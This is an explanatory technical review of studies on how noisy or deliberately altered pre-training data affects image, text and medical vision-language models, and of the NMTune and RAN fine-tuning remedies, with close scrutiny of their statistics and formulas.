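C(Z) is the covariance matrix of the new features, and its off-diagonal entries measure how strongly each pair of features varies together. Suppose there are only two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9. The loss is then (0.81 + 0.81)/2 = 0.81, the points lie mostly along one diagonal, and the entropy is about 0.48. If training brings the covariance to zero, the loss falls to zero, the cloud of points becomes round, and the entropy rises to 0.69, the maximum for two features.

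The third loss strengthens the leading direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}} = -\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_{j=1}^{D}\sigma_j}$$

This loss equals −0.6 for the spectrum (6, 2, 1, 1) and −0.4 for (4, 2, 2, 2), so minimising it favours the first. It partly counteracts the covariance loss. In the example with two features, removing the covariance lowered the leading direction's share from 81% to 50%. NMTune therefore balances the two losses, favouring one strong direction with the rest of the information spread over many others.

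The complete loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{SVD}}\right), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

With such a low weight, the extra losses affect the training only slightly. The third, for example, always lies between −1 and 0, so it never changes the total loss by more than 0.01. The method also needs little computing time. Running all 14 in-domain tasks took 8.23 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7.96 for MLP tuning and 5.01 for linear probing. RAN, the medical method from 2024, reuses two of the three losses.

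### Results on widely used models

Chen and colleagues also tried NMTune on large models that other developers had trained on web data, including the two in the table. ViT-L is a large vision transformer, a common type of image model, trained on LAION-2B with CLIP's method. OpenAI's text-ada-002 returns features for a piece of text through an online service, so outsiders can't see its weights. The text scores are averages over standard language tasks.

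| Model | Test | Linear probing | MLP tuning | NMTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B ViT-L | In-domain | 86.85 | 87.23 | 88.57 |
| LAION-2B ViT-L | Out-of-domain | 66.89 | 69.50 | 70.47 |
| text-ada-002 | In-domain | 56.96 | 63.89 | 65.99 |
| text-ada-002 | Out-of-domain | 44.06 | 51.30 | 53.48 |

NMTune did best in every row, but comparing it with linear probing overstates the effect of its special losses, because part of the gain comes from its MLP. Out-of-domain, ViT-L gained 3.6 points over linear probing, 2.6 of them from the MLP. For text-ada-002, the MLP accounts for 7.2 of the 9.4 points. Averaged over the five image models that Chen and colleagues tested, the MLP added 0.2 points in-domain and 1.4 out-of-domain, and the three losses added another 1.1 points in each setting.

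A gain of about one point is useful for so little extra work, but it doesn't show whether NMTune repaired any damage from noise. These models have no counterparts pre-trained on clean data, so nobody knows how much accuracy they lost to noise. The ten ResNet-50 models do allow that comparison. Adding the three losses to MLP tuning raised in-domain accuracy by 1.1 points for the clean ImageNet model, 0.9 for the one with 5% noise and 1.1 for the one with 10%. For YFCC15M, the corresponding gains were 1.2, 1.3 and 1.0 points. A method that specifically removed the effects of added noise should help the noisy models more, but NMTune helped them all about equally, as a good general-purpose regulariser (a loss that discourages overfitting) would.

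The evidence on medical images is weaker still. The tissue dataset, PatchCamelyon, is the only medical one among the 14 tasks. For four of the five large image models, its linear-probing score matches the score for the house-number dataset to two decimal places, and the two datasets are also listed as the same size. One set of figures was probably copied by mistake.

Chen and colleagues also switched the losses on and off to see which of them mattered. The table gives average in-domain accuracy.

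| Losses added to MLP tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 5% noise | YFCC15M, clean | YFCC15M, 5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.96 | 73.97 | 66.11 | 66.19 |
| Consistency | 74.16 | 74.24 | 66.27 | 66.31 |
| Covariance | 74.41 | 74.20 | 66.51 | 66.47 |
| Leading singular value | 72.21 | 73.49 | 65.08 | 65.24 |
| Consistency and covariance | 74.74 | 74.32 | 67.03 | 66.83 |
| All three | 75.06 | 74.87 | 67.34 | 67.44 |

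The covariance loss helped the most of the three. The loss for the leading singular value reduced accuracy when used alone, by 1.75 points for the clean ImageNet model, but helped a little when combined with the other two. The table isn't quite a fair test of this loss because it covers only in-domain tasks, and the loss is meant to improve out-of-domain accuracy.

Chen and colleagues report that NMTune removes the odd advantage of slight noise, so the clean model performs best in-domain. The last row supports this for ImageNet but not for YFCC15M, where the model with 5% noise still leads by 0.1 points. They also report that NMTune did worse than plain linear probing for almost every model on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, perhaps because it strengthens only one direction where that task needs several.

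### Larger models and deeper fine-tuning

All ten models in the first study were ResNet-50s. In *Learning with Noisy Foundation Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with the same design as BiomedCLIP's image encoder. For contrastive training, they combined YFCC15M with another captioned dataset to reach about 27 million pairs. They found the same slight in-domain gains and steady out-of-domain losses. Noise harmed the transformer's pre-training more than ResNet-50's. At 30% noise, ImageNet accuracy fell by 10.6 points for the transformer and 6.9 for ResNet-50.

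They consider 27 million pairs small compared with the data behind commercial models. The small size is less of a problem for medicine, since BiomedCLIP and MedSigLIP were trained on datasets of comparable size.

The extension also tested LoRA and full fine-tuning, which change the features instead of keeping them frozen. LoRA reduced the differences between clean and noisy models, in both in-domain gains and out-of-domain losses, and full fine-tuning reduced them further. After full fine-tuning, the differences were no longer prominent for ResNet-50, but a significant gap remained for ViT-B/16. A hospital with access to a model's weights can therefore probably undo some, but not all, of the harm by training more of them. NMTune also works with LoRA. Since LoRA already changes the features, NMTune then needs only its three losses and no extra MLP.

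Slight noise in pre-training again had only a tiny benefit on tasks other than classification. With 5% noise, scores for finding and outlining objects in photographs rose by 0.1 points with three methods and by 0.5 with a fourth. With 30% noise, all four scores were lower than with clean pre-training.

Errors in medical labels tend to cluster, as with the emphysema labels that mostly referred to air under the skin, so random errors imitate them poorly. Chen and colleagues tested one form of clustering by putting wrong labels only into ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. Slight noise still helped in-domain, but on tasks that involved the affected classes, accuracy stopped improving and began to fall at a lower noise ratio. Out-of-domain accuracy fell throughout. A hospital should therefore worry most about pre-training errors that concern the same diagnoses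 as its own task. The wrong labels in this test followed no consistent pattern, and a recurring mistake, such as always confusing the same two diseases, could well do more damage.

*Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that image generators can also benefit from slight noise, with a low rate of errors in the text or labels that guide the model improving both the pre-trained model and versions later adapted from it.

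### Random text in language models

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, studied the question in language models, which learn by predicting the next token. They trained small GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text mixed with sequences of random tokens, to imitate the gibberish that web crawlers pick up. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data. On clean text, the prediction loss rose by only about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%.

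Their explanation starts from the assumption that gibberish and real text never share an opening. A model can then learn what follows gibberish without changing much of what it predicts after an ordinary sentence. Let p<sub>c</sub> be the probability that a model trained on clean text gives to the next token of real text, and p<sub>n</sub> the much smaller probability it gives to the next random token. Suppose the model must give up k units of probability on real text to gain one unit on noise. If α is the share of noise in the data, the trade lowers the total loss only when

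$$\alpha > \frac{k\,p_n}{p_c + k\,p_n}$$

With made-up values of 0.05 for p<sub>c</sub>, 0.00002 for p<sub>n</sub> and 1,000 for k, the threshold is 29%. Below it, the same model is best for both the mixed data and clean text.

This reassurance does not apply to swapped captions, because it depends on the model being able to keep clean and noisy data apart. A chest X-ray with another patient's report is still an ordinary chest X-ray, so the model sees the same kind of image with right and wrong text. It can't separate correct pairs from incorrect ones the way it can separate gibberish from English.

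Ru and colleagues also trained classifiers on their models' frozen features for four text tasks. With a linear probe, average accuracy was 71.16% for the clean model and 71.26% for the model with 20% noise. Noise made of random tokens from a narrow band of the vocabulary gave a lower prediction loss than ordinary random noise but reduced accuracy to 69.78%, so a developer who watches only the training loss could miss damage to the features. The drop disappeared with MLP tuning, where the same model scored 71.08% and the clean model scored 71.02%.

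One of their results goes against the finding that noise always hurts out-of-domain performance. The models trained with added random noise had lower prediction loss than the clean model on text from scientific papers and Wikipedia, which none of them had trained on. Random noise and wrong labels may have different effects, or the out-of-domain finding may hold for image classification but not for text prediction.

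Their own remedy adds small random changes to the features and trains the classifier so that its gradients (the directions in which training would adjust it) stay the same. Like NMTune, it also helped models without added noise. With a linear probe, it raised accuracy by 0.7 points for the clean GPT-2 but only 0.2 points for the model with 20% noise.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found larger effects on prediction in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*. They trained a model with one billion parameters and replaced up to 15% of its training sequences with random tokens. On passages whose last word depends on the wider context, perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose from 113.7 to 159.7. On the logarithmic scale that Ru and colleagues used, which makes such differences look smaller, the increase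 is roughly 7%, still well above 1%. Part of the reason may be that Guo and colleagues trained this model on only about 1.6 billion tokens, while Ru and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 200 billion. A model that has seen so little text is probably harmed more when some of it is useless.

### Whether the spectrum explains the effect

Chen and colleagues present the flatter spectrum as the reason for the changes in accuracy. In the 2024 extension, they call the link a strong correlation, which fits the evidence better. The same trends appeared in two types of network and two types of pre-training, so the correlation is unlikely to be an accident. *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?* (2025) found something similar in the weights of classifiers trained directly on wrong labels. Past a certain error rate, the largest singular values fell quickly and the spectrum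 flattened.

But entropy does not predict accuracy well. As noise increases, entropy keeps rising, while in-domain accuracy first rises and then falls. To explain this, Chen and colleagues have to assume that the extra directions hold useful information at first and memorised errors later, and entropy can't distinguish the two. MLP tuning is another poor fit, since it generally improved in-domain scores over linear probing but often lowered entropy.

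The NMTune results also do not establish that changing the spectrum improves accuracy. NMTune did both, but it also kept the new features close to the old ones and made them less redundant, and it helped models pre-trained on clean data as much as those pre-trained on noisy data. The part of NMTune that acts directly on the leading direction hurt in-domain performance when used alone, and Chen and colleagues did not report its separate effect out-of-domain.

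Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, intervened more directly, though on a different problem. They put wrong labels into the linear probe's data, left pre-training unchanged, and then restricted the probe to the strongest directions in the features. With 40% wrong labels, this restriction raised accuracy by up to 36 points over a standard probe that could use every direction. So weak directions can give a classifier room to fit errors. But a carefully tuned probe with access to every direction did better still, so the weak directions did not have to cause harm. Wang and Zhang therefore present their method as a way to diagnose the problem rather than fix it.

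For language models, Guo and colleagues propose a mechanism that involves attention (the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones) rather than the spectrum. They found that during training on noisy text, random tokens drew increasingly on other random tokens, as if one could help predict the next. A short preliminary training run on artificial sequences with real structure reversed this trend and lowered the loss. Only a developer who controls pre-training can use this remedy, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism operates in image encoders.

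The flatter spectrum therefore plausibly explains part of the harm in image models, but it could also be a by-product of whatever causes that harm. To test this, researchers could take a clean encoder, flatten its feature spectrum as much as 10% noise would, without adding any wrong labels, and check whether out-of-domain accuracy falls.

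## Medical models pre-trained on attacked images and captions (2024)

In 2024, Han and colleagues studied two questions that the studies of photographs and web text had left open, namely whether medical models react to noise in the same way and whether it matters that someone altered the data on purpose. They knew of no earlier study of this kind. They trained one model on unaltered radiology figures and eight more on partly altered copies, then compared how well each served as the basis for four medical tasks. The models got worse as the share of altered data rose, losing between 1.4 and 4.4 points at the highest share. There is much weaker evidence that a little noise helps, or that deliberate alterations do more harm than accidental ones.

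### How the noisy models were made

Every model started as a CLIP ViT-L/14 pre-trained on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. Han and colleagues then trained it for 30 passes over the 59,958 training pairs of ROCOv2. They altered a random 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of those pairs, which is about 3,000 pairs at 5% and about 18,000 at 30%. The noise therefore entered at a second, medical stage of pre-training. This design is realistic because Google built MedSigLIP in two similar stages, though with far more medical pairs.

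The ROCOv2 dataset has errors of its own, so even the model at γ = 0% learned from them. *ROCOv2* (Rückert, Bloch and colleagues, 2024) reports captions that call an obvious CT scan an MRI, captions that don't name the type of scan, and very rare cases where an image has a caption from another publication.

For image noise, Han and colleagues changed the pixels slightly so that an existing CLIP encoder would produce features similar to those of an unrelated medical image. They intended the change to be invisible to a human reader, but they don't report the maximum change they allowed. For caption noise, they had a language model rewrite a few words, for example to reverse a finding or name a different body part. ROCOv2 captions average about 21 words, so most of each caption stayed the same.

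An altered caption is wrong about its image, but an altered image still shows what its caption describes, and a radiologist would call the pair correct. Training on such pairs resembles adversarial training, a standard defence in which a model learns from attacked images with the right labels.

To check that the alterations worked, Han and colleagues tested the altered data on models that had already been trained. With 5,000 altered images, BiomedCLIP's similarity score between the image and the unrelated image's caption rose from 0.174 to 0.312, and three other CLIP models showed similar increases. LLaVA-Med, a medical model that writes text, described altered images in words closer to the unrelated caption (0.483, up from 0.246). To test the captions, they had three models turn each one into a picture and compared it with the original image. With UniDiffuser, the similarity fell from 0.431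 to 0.274. The results for the other two, LLaVA-Med and Mini-GPT4, are hard to interpret because both models produce text, and Han and colleagues don't explain how they got pictures from them.

All of these checks are test-time attacks, so they don't show what a model learns when it trains on the altered pairs.

### The four test datasets

Han and colleagues fine-tuned on one dataset for each type of task and took the out-of-domain test from another.

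| Dataset | Contents | Role | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays, 14 findings | In-domain | 22,424 images |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays, 14 labels | Out-of-domain | 668 images |
| SLAKE | 14,028 questions about 642 X-rays, CT and MRI scans | In-domain | 2,070 questions about 96 images |
| VQA-RAD | 3,515 questions about 315 head, chest and abdominal images | Out-of-domain | 451 questions |

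The ChestX-ray14 test labels come from the same software as the training labels and contain the same kinds of mistakes. Better labels exist for 1,962 test images, a small part of the collection. Radiologists settled these labels by discussion for Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*.

The way Han and colleagues split ChestX-ray14 may also have raised the scores on it. The dataset has 30,805 patients, with an average of between three and four images each. The training, validation and test sets hold exactly 70%, 10% and 20% of the images, which suggests a split by image rather than by patient. If so, many patients appear in both the training and test sets, which would raise the scores of all nine models, probably by similar amounts.

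Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018), in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, collected the VQA-RAD questions by asking 15 clinical trainees to write what they would ask a colleague. Han and colleagues treated question answering as classification, where the model picks an answer from a fixed list. An extra network module first combines the image and question features. This module presumably needs training as well, so "linear probing" is a loose name for their method on SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

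### How much accuracy the models lost

The table gives the linear-probe scores. The 0% column is the same model in both rows for each dataset.

| Dataset | Altered part | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Images | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| ChestX-ray14 | Captions | 80.3 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| SLAKE | Images | 82.3 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
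| SLAKE | Captions | 82.3 | 82.9 | 83.1 | 81.5 | 80.4 |
| CheXpert | Images | 82.2 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| CheXpert | Captions | 82.2 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| VQA-RAD | Images | 71.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| VQA-RAD | Captions | 71.2 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 69.8 | 68.9 |

As Chen and colleagues found with photographs, slight noise raised the in-domain scores, while the out-of-domain scores fell as soon as any noise was added. Han and colleagues suggest that slight noise acts as a regulariser. The size of the losses matters more to a hospital. At 5% noise, the largest loss was 0.9 points, on CheXpert. At 30% noise, meaning 30% of the images misled an encoder, the loss on CheXpert was 4.4 points.

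Image noise changed the scores more than caption noise on all four datasets. Han and colleagues conclude that altered images disrupt a model's features more than altered captions do. That may be right, but they had no common scale for comparing the two alterations. A larger change to the pixels or a more thorough rewriting of the captions could have produced a different ranking. The X-ray tests also use only the image encoder, which caption noise affects indirectly, through the contrastive loss.

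Surprisingly, image noise did more harm, even though the altered images kept their correct captions. One possible reason is that adversarial training often reduces accuracy on clean images. It also usually makes a model harder to fool, but Han and colleagues did not attack the finished models, so their results don't show whether that happened here. When they write that moderate noise improves "robustness", they mean scores on unaltered images.

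### How much of this could be chance

A score depends partly on which images or questions happen to be in the test set. If a model gets a share p of n independent test items right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For the clean model on VQA-RAD, p is 0.712 and n is 451, which gives a margin of ±4.2 points, larger than the whole fall from 71.2 to 67.5. On ChestX-ray14, with 22,424 images, the margin for a single finding is ±0.5 points, so the rise of 1.2 points at 5% image noise is too large to be explained by the choice of test images alone. The margin is about ±3 points for CheXpert's 668 images and about ±1.6 for SLAKE's 2,070 questions.

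The margin for VQA-RAD is probably too narrow. According to Lau and colleagues, the 451 test questions consist of 300 original questions and 151 paraphrases of them. If a model that answers a question correctly nearly always gets its paraphrase right too, the effective sample size is close to 300 and the margin is about ±5 points.

Three of the five VQA-RAD scores for image noise also can't come from counting correct answers out of 451. For instance, 304 correct answers would give 67.4% and 305 would give 67.6%, so no count gives the reported 67.5%. Han and colleagues may have counted only questions with a closed set of answers, such as yes or no, as they say they did for SLAKE. Closed questions make up 58% of the original questions in VQA-RAD. If the test set has the same share, about 260 questions would remain, and the margin of error would be ±5.5 points.

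However, a margin for one score overstates the uncertainty of a comparison, because both models answered the same questions. A loss of 3.7 points on 451 questions means about 17 fewer right answers. If only one of the two models was right on 45 questions, the margin for the difference would be about ±2.9 points, which is smaller than the loss. If that happened on 90 questions, the margin would be about ±4.1 points, and the loss could be due to chance. Han and colleagues don't report how many questions only one model got right.

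Han and colleagues also computed both accuracy and AUC without labelling which one the X-ray scores in their main results use. Their text calls the linear-probe results accuracy, but most of the 14 findings are rare in ChestX-ray14, so a classifier that always answered "absent" would average well over 90% accuracy. A score of 80.3 makes more sense as an AUC of 0.803. The margin of error for an AUC depends mainly on how many test images show the finding. If 1,000 of the 22,424 test images show it, the margin is about ±1.7 points for one finding, and averaging over 14 findings narrows it further.

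Chance also affects training, through which pairs are altered and the order in which the model sees them. Researchers usually account for this by training several models at each noise ratio and reporting how much their scores vary. Han and colleagues report no repeated runs. This is common in medical imaging. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) looked at 221 papers on outlining structures in medical images and found that more than half did not assess variability and only one gave confidence intervals.

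Even without repeats, the overall decline is unlikely to be due to chance. On ChestX-ray14, the four image-noise models rank exactly in order of noise, from best at 5% to worst at 30%, and so do the four caption-noise models. If noise had no effect, each set would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in that order, and the chance of both doing so would be 1 in 576.

The gain from slight noise has no such support. Both 5% models beat the clean model on ChestX-ray14, by 1.2 and 1.0 points, but both were compared with the same clean model. If that model's training run was unlucky, this could explain both gains and those on SLAKE. The clean model did score highest on CheXpert and VQA-RAD, so it can't have been bad in general, and Chen and colleagues had found a similar small gain with other data. The effect may be real, but establishing it would take more than one clean model.

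### Random noise against crafted captions

The word "adversarial" suggests more damage than random errors would cause. Han and colleagues tested this for captions by training further models with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve) added to the caption input. They don't say exactly where they added it. Numbers can't be added to words, so they presumably added the noise to the numerical form in which the text encoder receives the words. The table gives linear-probe scores on ChestX-ray14, where the clean model scored 80.3.

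| Caption noise | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted edits | 81.3 | 80.4 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| Random noise | 80.6 | 79.8 | 79.1 | 78.2 |
| Difference | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The models with random noise did slightly worse at every ratio. Han and colleagues write that random noise also degrades performance faster as the ratio rises, but in their results both sets of models lost 2.4 points between 5% and 30%. The differences are small and come from single runs on one dataset, and the two types of noise may not be equally strong. Still, there is no sign in these results that crafted edits are especially damaging.

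A likely reason is that Han and colleagues designed the edits to make captions misdescribe the image while changing few words. They did not search for the captions that would most harm a model in training, which an attacker with that aim would do.

The edits may also have been too subtle for the model to detect. Reversing a finding often means adding or removing a word such as "not", and models trained like CLIP handle negation poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari et al., 2025) tested current models on 79,000 examples, some of them medical, and found that they often did no better than chance. *Improving Negation Understanding in Medical Vision-Language Models via Contrastive Fine-Tuning* (Vu and Sheshappanavar, 2025) found the same weakness in CheXagent, a chest X-ray model. When asked for images without fluid around the lung, CheXagent frequently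 returned images that showed fluid, and its features for descriptions with and without fluid were often close together. This study tested only 70 images and one condition, but its result is consistent with the larger study.

Under a contrastive loss, an attack that barely changes a caption's similarity to its image could do limited damage. For example, in a batch of 16 pairs, the size Han and colleagues report, an image might have similarity 0.8 with its correct caption and 0.2 with the other 15. At a temperature of 0.1, replacing the correct caption with an unrelated one, also at 0.2, makes the loss gradient with respect to the pair's similarity about 26 times as large. Inserting a "not" that only lowers the similarity to 0.75 makes it 1.6 times as large. The other captions in the batch describe other images, so training rarely requires the model to distinguish a finding from its denial.

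This is an explanation after the fact, since Han and colleagues did not measure how far their edits moved the caption features. If it is right, such edits should do more harm to models that understand negation better. When Vu and Sheshappanavar fine-tuned CheXagent on opposed pairs of images and descriptions, its accuracy on negated searches rose by nearly 15%. A model trained that way would presumably also learn more from a caption with an incorrect "not".

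Crafted edits do have one advantage for an attacker: they are hard to find. A filter or a human reviewer would probably notice a scrambled caption, but a caption that denies a visible nodule reads like any other. For images, the experiment can't separate the effect of deliberate noise from that of random noise, because Han and colleagues did not train another set of models on random pixel changes of the same size.

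### Whether out-of-domain scores always fall

Han and colleagues state that out-of-domain performance falls consistently as noise increases. The 16 linear-probe results for CheXpert and VQA-RAD are consistent with this, as each is lower than the one before it. But it isn't clear what the CheXpert scores cover, because CheXpert's labels differ from those of ChestX-ray14.

Apart from "no finding", seven labels appear in both ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert: enlarged heart, oedema, consolidation, pneumonia, atelectasis, collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. CheXpert also has labels for fractures and for support devices such as tubes, and a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14 has no output for either. Emphysema, fibrosis and hernia appear only in ChestX-ray14. Han and colleagues don't explain how they matched the two lists. They may have averaged over the shared findings, or paired up labels that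 roughly correspond, such as "mass" and "lung lesion". Or they may have trained a new classifier on CheXpert, in which case the test was not out-of-domain.

VQA-RAD raises a similar doubt. A classifier trained on SLAKE can only give answers from SLAKE's list, which may not include all of the 486 different answers that Lau and colleagues counted for their original questions. If Han and colleagues instead trained on VQA-RAD's own questions, the model had probably seen the test images before, because *BPI-MVQA* reports that the training and test questions each cover about 315 images, and the whole dataset has only 315. These doubts don't affect the comparison between noise ratios within one dataset, provided the procedure stayed the same, but they do affect what we can conclude from it about moving a model to another hospital.

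Han and colleagues also tested the models without fine-tuning, using zero-shot classification. The model compares each X-ray with two short texts, such as "Atelectasis" and "No atelectasis", and chooses the closer one. The table gives the AUC multiplied by 100.

| Dataset | Altered part | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Images | 65.2 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 64.1 | 63.5 |
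| ChestX-ray14 | Captions | 65.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 | 64.7 | 64.1 |
| CheXpert | Images | 68.6 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 67.8 | 67.1 |
| CheXpert | Captions | 68.6 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 67.6 |

Here slight noise also raised the CheXpert score, at both 5% and 10% with altered images and at 5% with altered captions. This doesn't strictly contradict the claim about out-of-domain tests, because neither X-ray collection is in-domain without fine-tuning data. But if slight noise had made the features less useful for classifying CheXpert's images, these scores should have fallen too. The linear probe's losses at 5% and 10% may therefore come from applying a classifier trained on one collection to another.

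The gains are too small to be conclusive. The largest is 0.9 points, but if the test used CheXpert's 668 test images, the margin of error for a finding present in 150 of them would be about ±5 points. The zero-shot scores also depend on how well each model separates positive prompts from negative ones, such as "atelectasis" from "no atelectasis". According to *Bi-MCQ* (2026), an earlier chest X-ray model, CheXzero, formalised diagnosis with such prompts. A model that barely separates them will score poorly however good its image features are, which may partly explain why all of these scores are so far below those of the linear probe.

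## The RAN fine-tuning method and what its results show (2024)

After measuring how much altered pre-training pairs reduce a model's performance, Han and colleagues proposed a fine-tuning method, Rectify Adversarial Noise (RAN), to recover some of that performance. RAN trains a small network on the model's fixed features and adds three losses, two of them taken from NMTune. On models pre-trained with noise, RAN scored higher than plain MLP tuning in all 32 comparisons, usually by about one point. But it also raised the clean model's scores by about one point, so most of the gain has little to do with noise.

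### How RAN works

RAN is a form of black-box tuning with five steps:

1. The pre-trained encoder turns each training image into a list of features, F, and does not change from then on.
2. A two-layer MLP turns F into new features, Z.
3. A classifier predicts the diagnosis from Z, and the cross-entropy loss scores its prediction.
4. Three further losses depend on how the new features are arranged.
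5. Training adjusts the MLP and the classifier to lower the total of all four losses.

For questions about images, a fusion module first combines the features of the image and the question. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.01\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{COV}}) + 0.015\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADV}}$$

The consistency loss, L<sub>MSE</sub>, and the covariance loss, L<sub>COV</sub>, have the same formulas and the same weight as in NMTune. L<sub>ADV</sub> replaces NMTune's loss for the leading singular value. Han and colleagues call it the adversarial loss, but it is meant to keep the classes apart. The extra losses are used only during training, so the finished classifier needs no more compute to run than one from MLP tuning with the same layers.

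Han and colleagues start from Chen and colleagues' finding that noise weakens the leading direction of the features. Yet they adopt the covariance loss, which tends to weaken that direction further, and drop the NMTune loss that counteracts the weakening, without explaining why.

### The class-separation loss on two classes

Han and colleagues argue that cross-entropy does not force a wide margin between classes, so altered examples can end up on the wrong side of a boundary. Their new loss rewards two things. It rewards distance between an image's features and the centres of the other classes, where a centre is the average position of a class. It also rewards a wide angle between the centres themselves. Written out to match their description, with n images, k classes and y<sub>i</sub> as the class of image i, the loss is

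$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ADV}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq y_i}\Big(\lVert z_i - c_j\rVert + \arccos(c_{y_i}\cdot c_j)\Big)$$

The formula printed in the paper differs from this description. It uses the distance from each image to the centre of its own class, c<sub>y<sub>i</sub></sub>, instead of the distance to the other centres, c<sub>j</sub>. Because of the minus sign, training on the printed formula would push images away from their own class.

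For example, suppose there are two features and two classes. The healthy centre is at (1, 0) and the pneumonia centre is at (0, 1), so the angle between them is 90 degrees, or 1.57 radians. The table shows the loss for one healthy X-ray at three positions, with the centres fixed.

| Position of the healthy X-ray | Distance to healthy centre | Distance to pneumonia centre | Loss as described | Loss as printed |
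|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), between the two | 0.63 | 0.89 | −2.47 | −2.20 |
| (1, 0), on the healthy centre | 0 | 1.41 | −2.99 | −1.57 |
| (0, 1), on the pneumonia centre | 1.41 | 0 | −1.57 | −2.99 |

Lower values are better, so the described version favours the healthy centre and the printed version favours the pneumonia centre. The printed formula probably contains a typing error. It sums a distance over all the other classes, but the distance is the same each time, so the sum serves no purpose. The new loss also raised accuracy when used alone, which would be surprising if training pushed images out of their own class.

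The loss has only a small influence on training. Moving the X-ray from (0.8, 0.6) to the healthy centre lowers the loss by 0.52, or 0.008 after multiplying by its weight of 0.015. Raising the probability of the correct diagnosis from 90% to 91% lowers cross-entropy by more, 0.011.

Someone who wanted to reproduce RAN would have to settle several other points:

- The paper defines the distance on the encoder's original features, which never change. A loss on fixed features can't train the MLP, so Han and colleagues presumably used the new features Z, as in the formula above.
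- A chest X-ray can show several findings at once, and the paper doesn't say which class centre such an image belongs to.
- In the question-answering task, each answer is a class. "Yes" is then one class for every question it answers, from whether the image shows a left lung to whether it shows a disease, and it isn't obvious that these cases should have a common centre.
- The distances have no upper limit, so training can keep lowering the loss by making all the features larger. The consistency loss ignores overall size. The covariance loss does grow with it, which may be enough to hold it back.

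### Scores at each noise ratio

The table compares the methods on the models pre-trained with altered images. Han and colleagues tested NMTune only on X-rays and only on models pre-trained with noisy data.

| Dataset | Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | Linear probing | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| | MLP tuning | 81.2 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 79.0 |
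| | NMTune | not given | 82.6 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| | RAN | 82.5 or 81.9 | 82.9 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
| CheXpert | Linear probing | 82.2 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 78.5 | 77.8 |
| | MLP tuning | 82.9 | 82.2 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| | NMTune | not given | 82.7 | 81.6 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| | RAN | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 80.5 | 79.8 |
| SLAKE | Linear probing | 82.3 | 83.1 | 83.4 | 80.9 | 79.8 |
| | MLP tuning | 82.8 | 83.9 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
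| | RAN | 83.8 or 84.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| VQA-RAD | Linear probing | 71.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 69.1 | 67.5 |
| | MLP tuning | 71.9 | 71.3 | 70.9 | 69.9 | 68.0 |
| | RAN | 72.7 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 71.1 | 69.2 |

The MLP alone accounts for 0.4 to 1.0 points of the improvement over linear probing, so MLP tuning is the fairer comparison for RAN. RAN gained 0.4 to 1.6 points over MLP tuning on the noisy models in the table, and 0.3 to 1.3 points on the models pre-trained on altered captions. RAN did better in all 32 comparisons. These are not independent, since they share test sets and pre-trained models, but a method that made no difference would be unlikely to do better in every one.

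RAN has two weights to set, while MLP tuning has none. Han and colleagues say only that they set these weights empirically. If they chose them by looking at test scores, RAN had an advantage over MLP tuning.

Two cells in the 0% column hold two scores because the paper reports two for the same clean model. RAN scored 82.5 on ChestX-ray14 and 83.8 on SLAKE in the experiments that tested each loss separately, and 81.9 and 84.2, respectively, in the full results. Plain MLP tuning of the clean model also has two scores on each dataset, one listed with the altered-image models and one with the altered-caption models. These differ by 0.1 to 0.3 points, while the linear-probe scores are identical throughout. Han and colleagues may have trained the MLP more than once from different random starts. If so, the differences give a rough idea of how much a score can change by chance, which is up to 0.6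 points for RAN.

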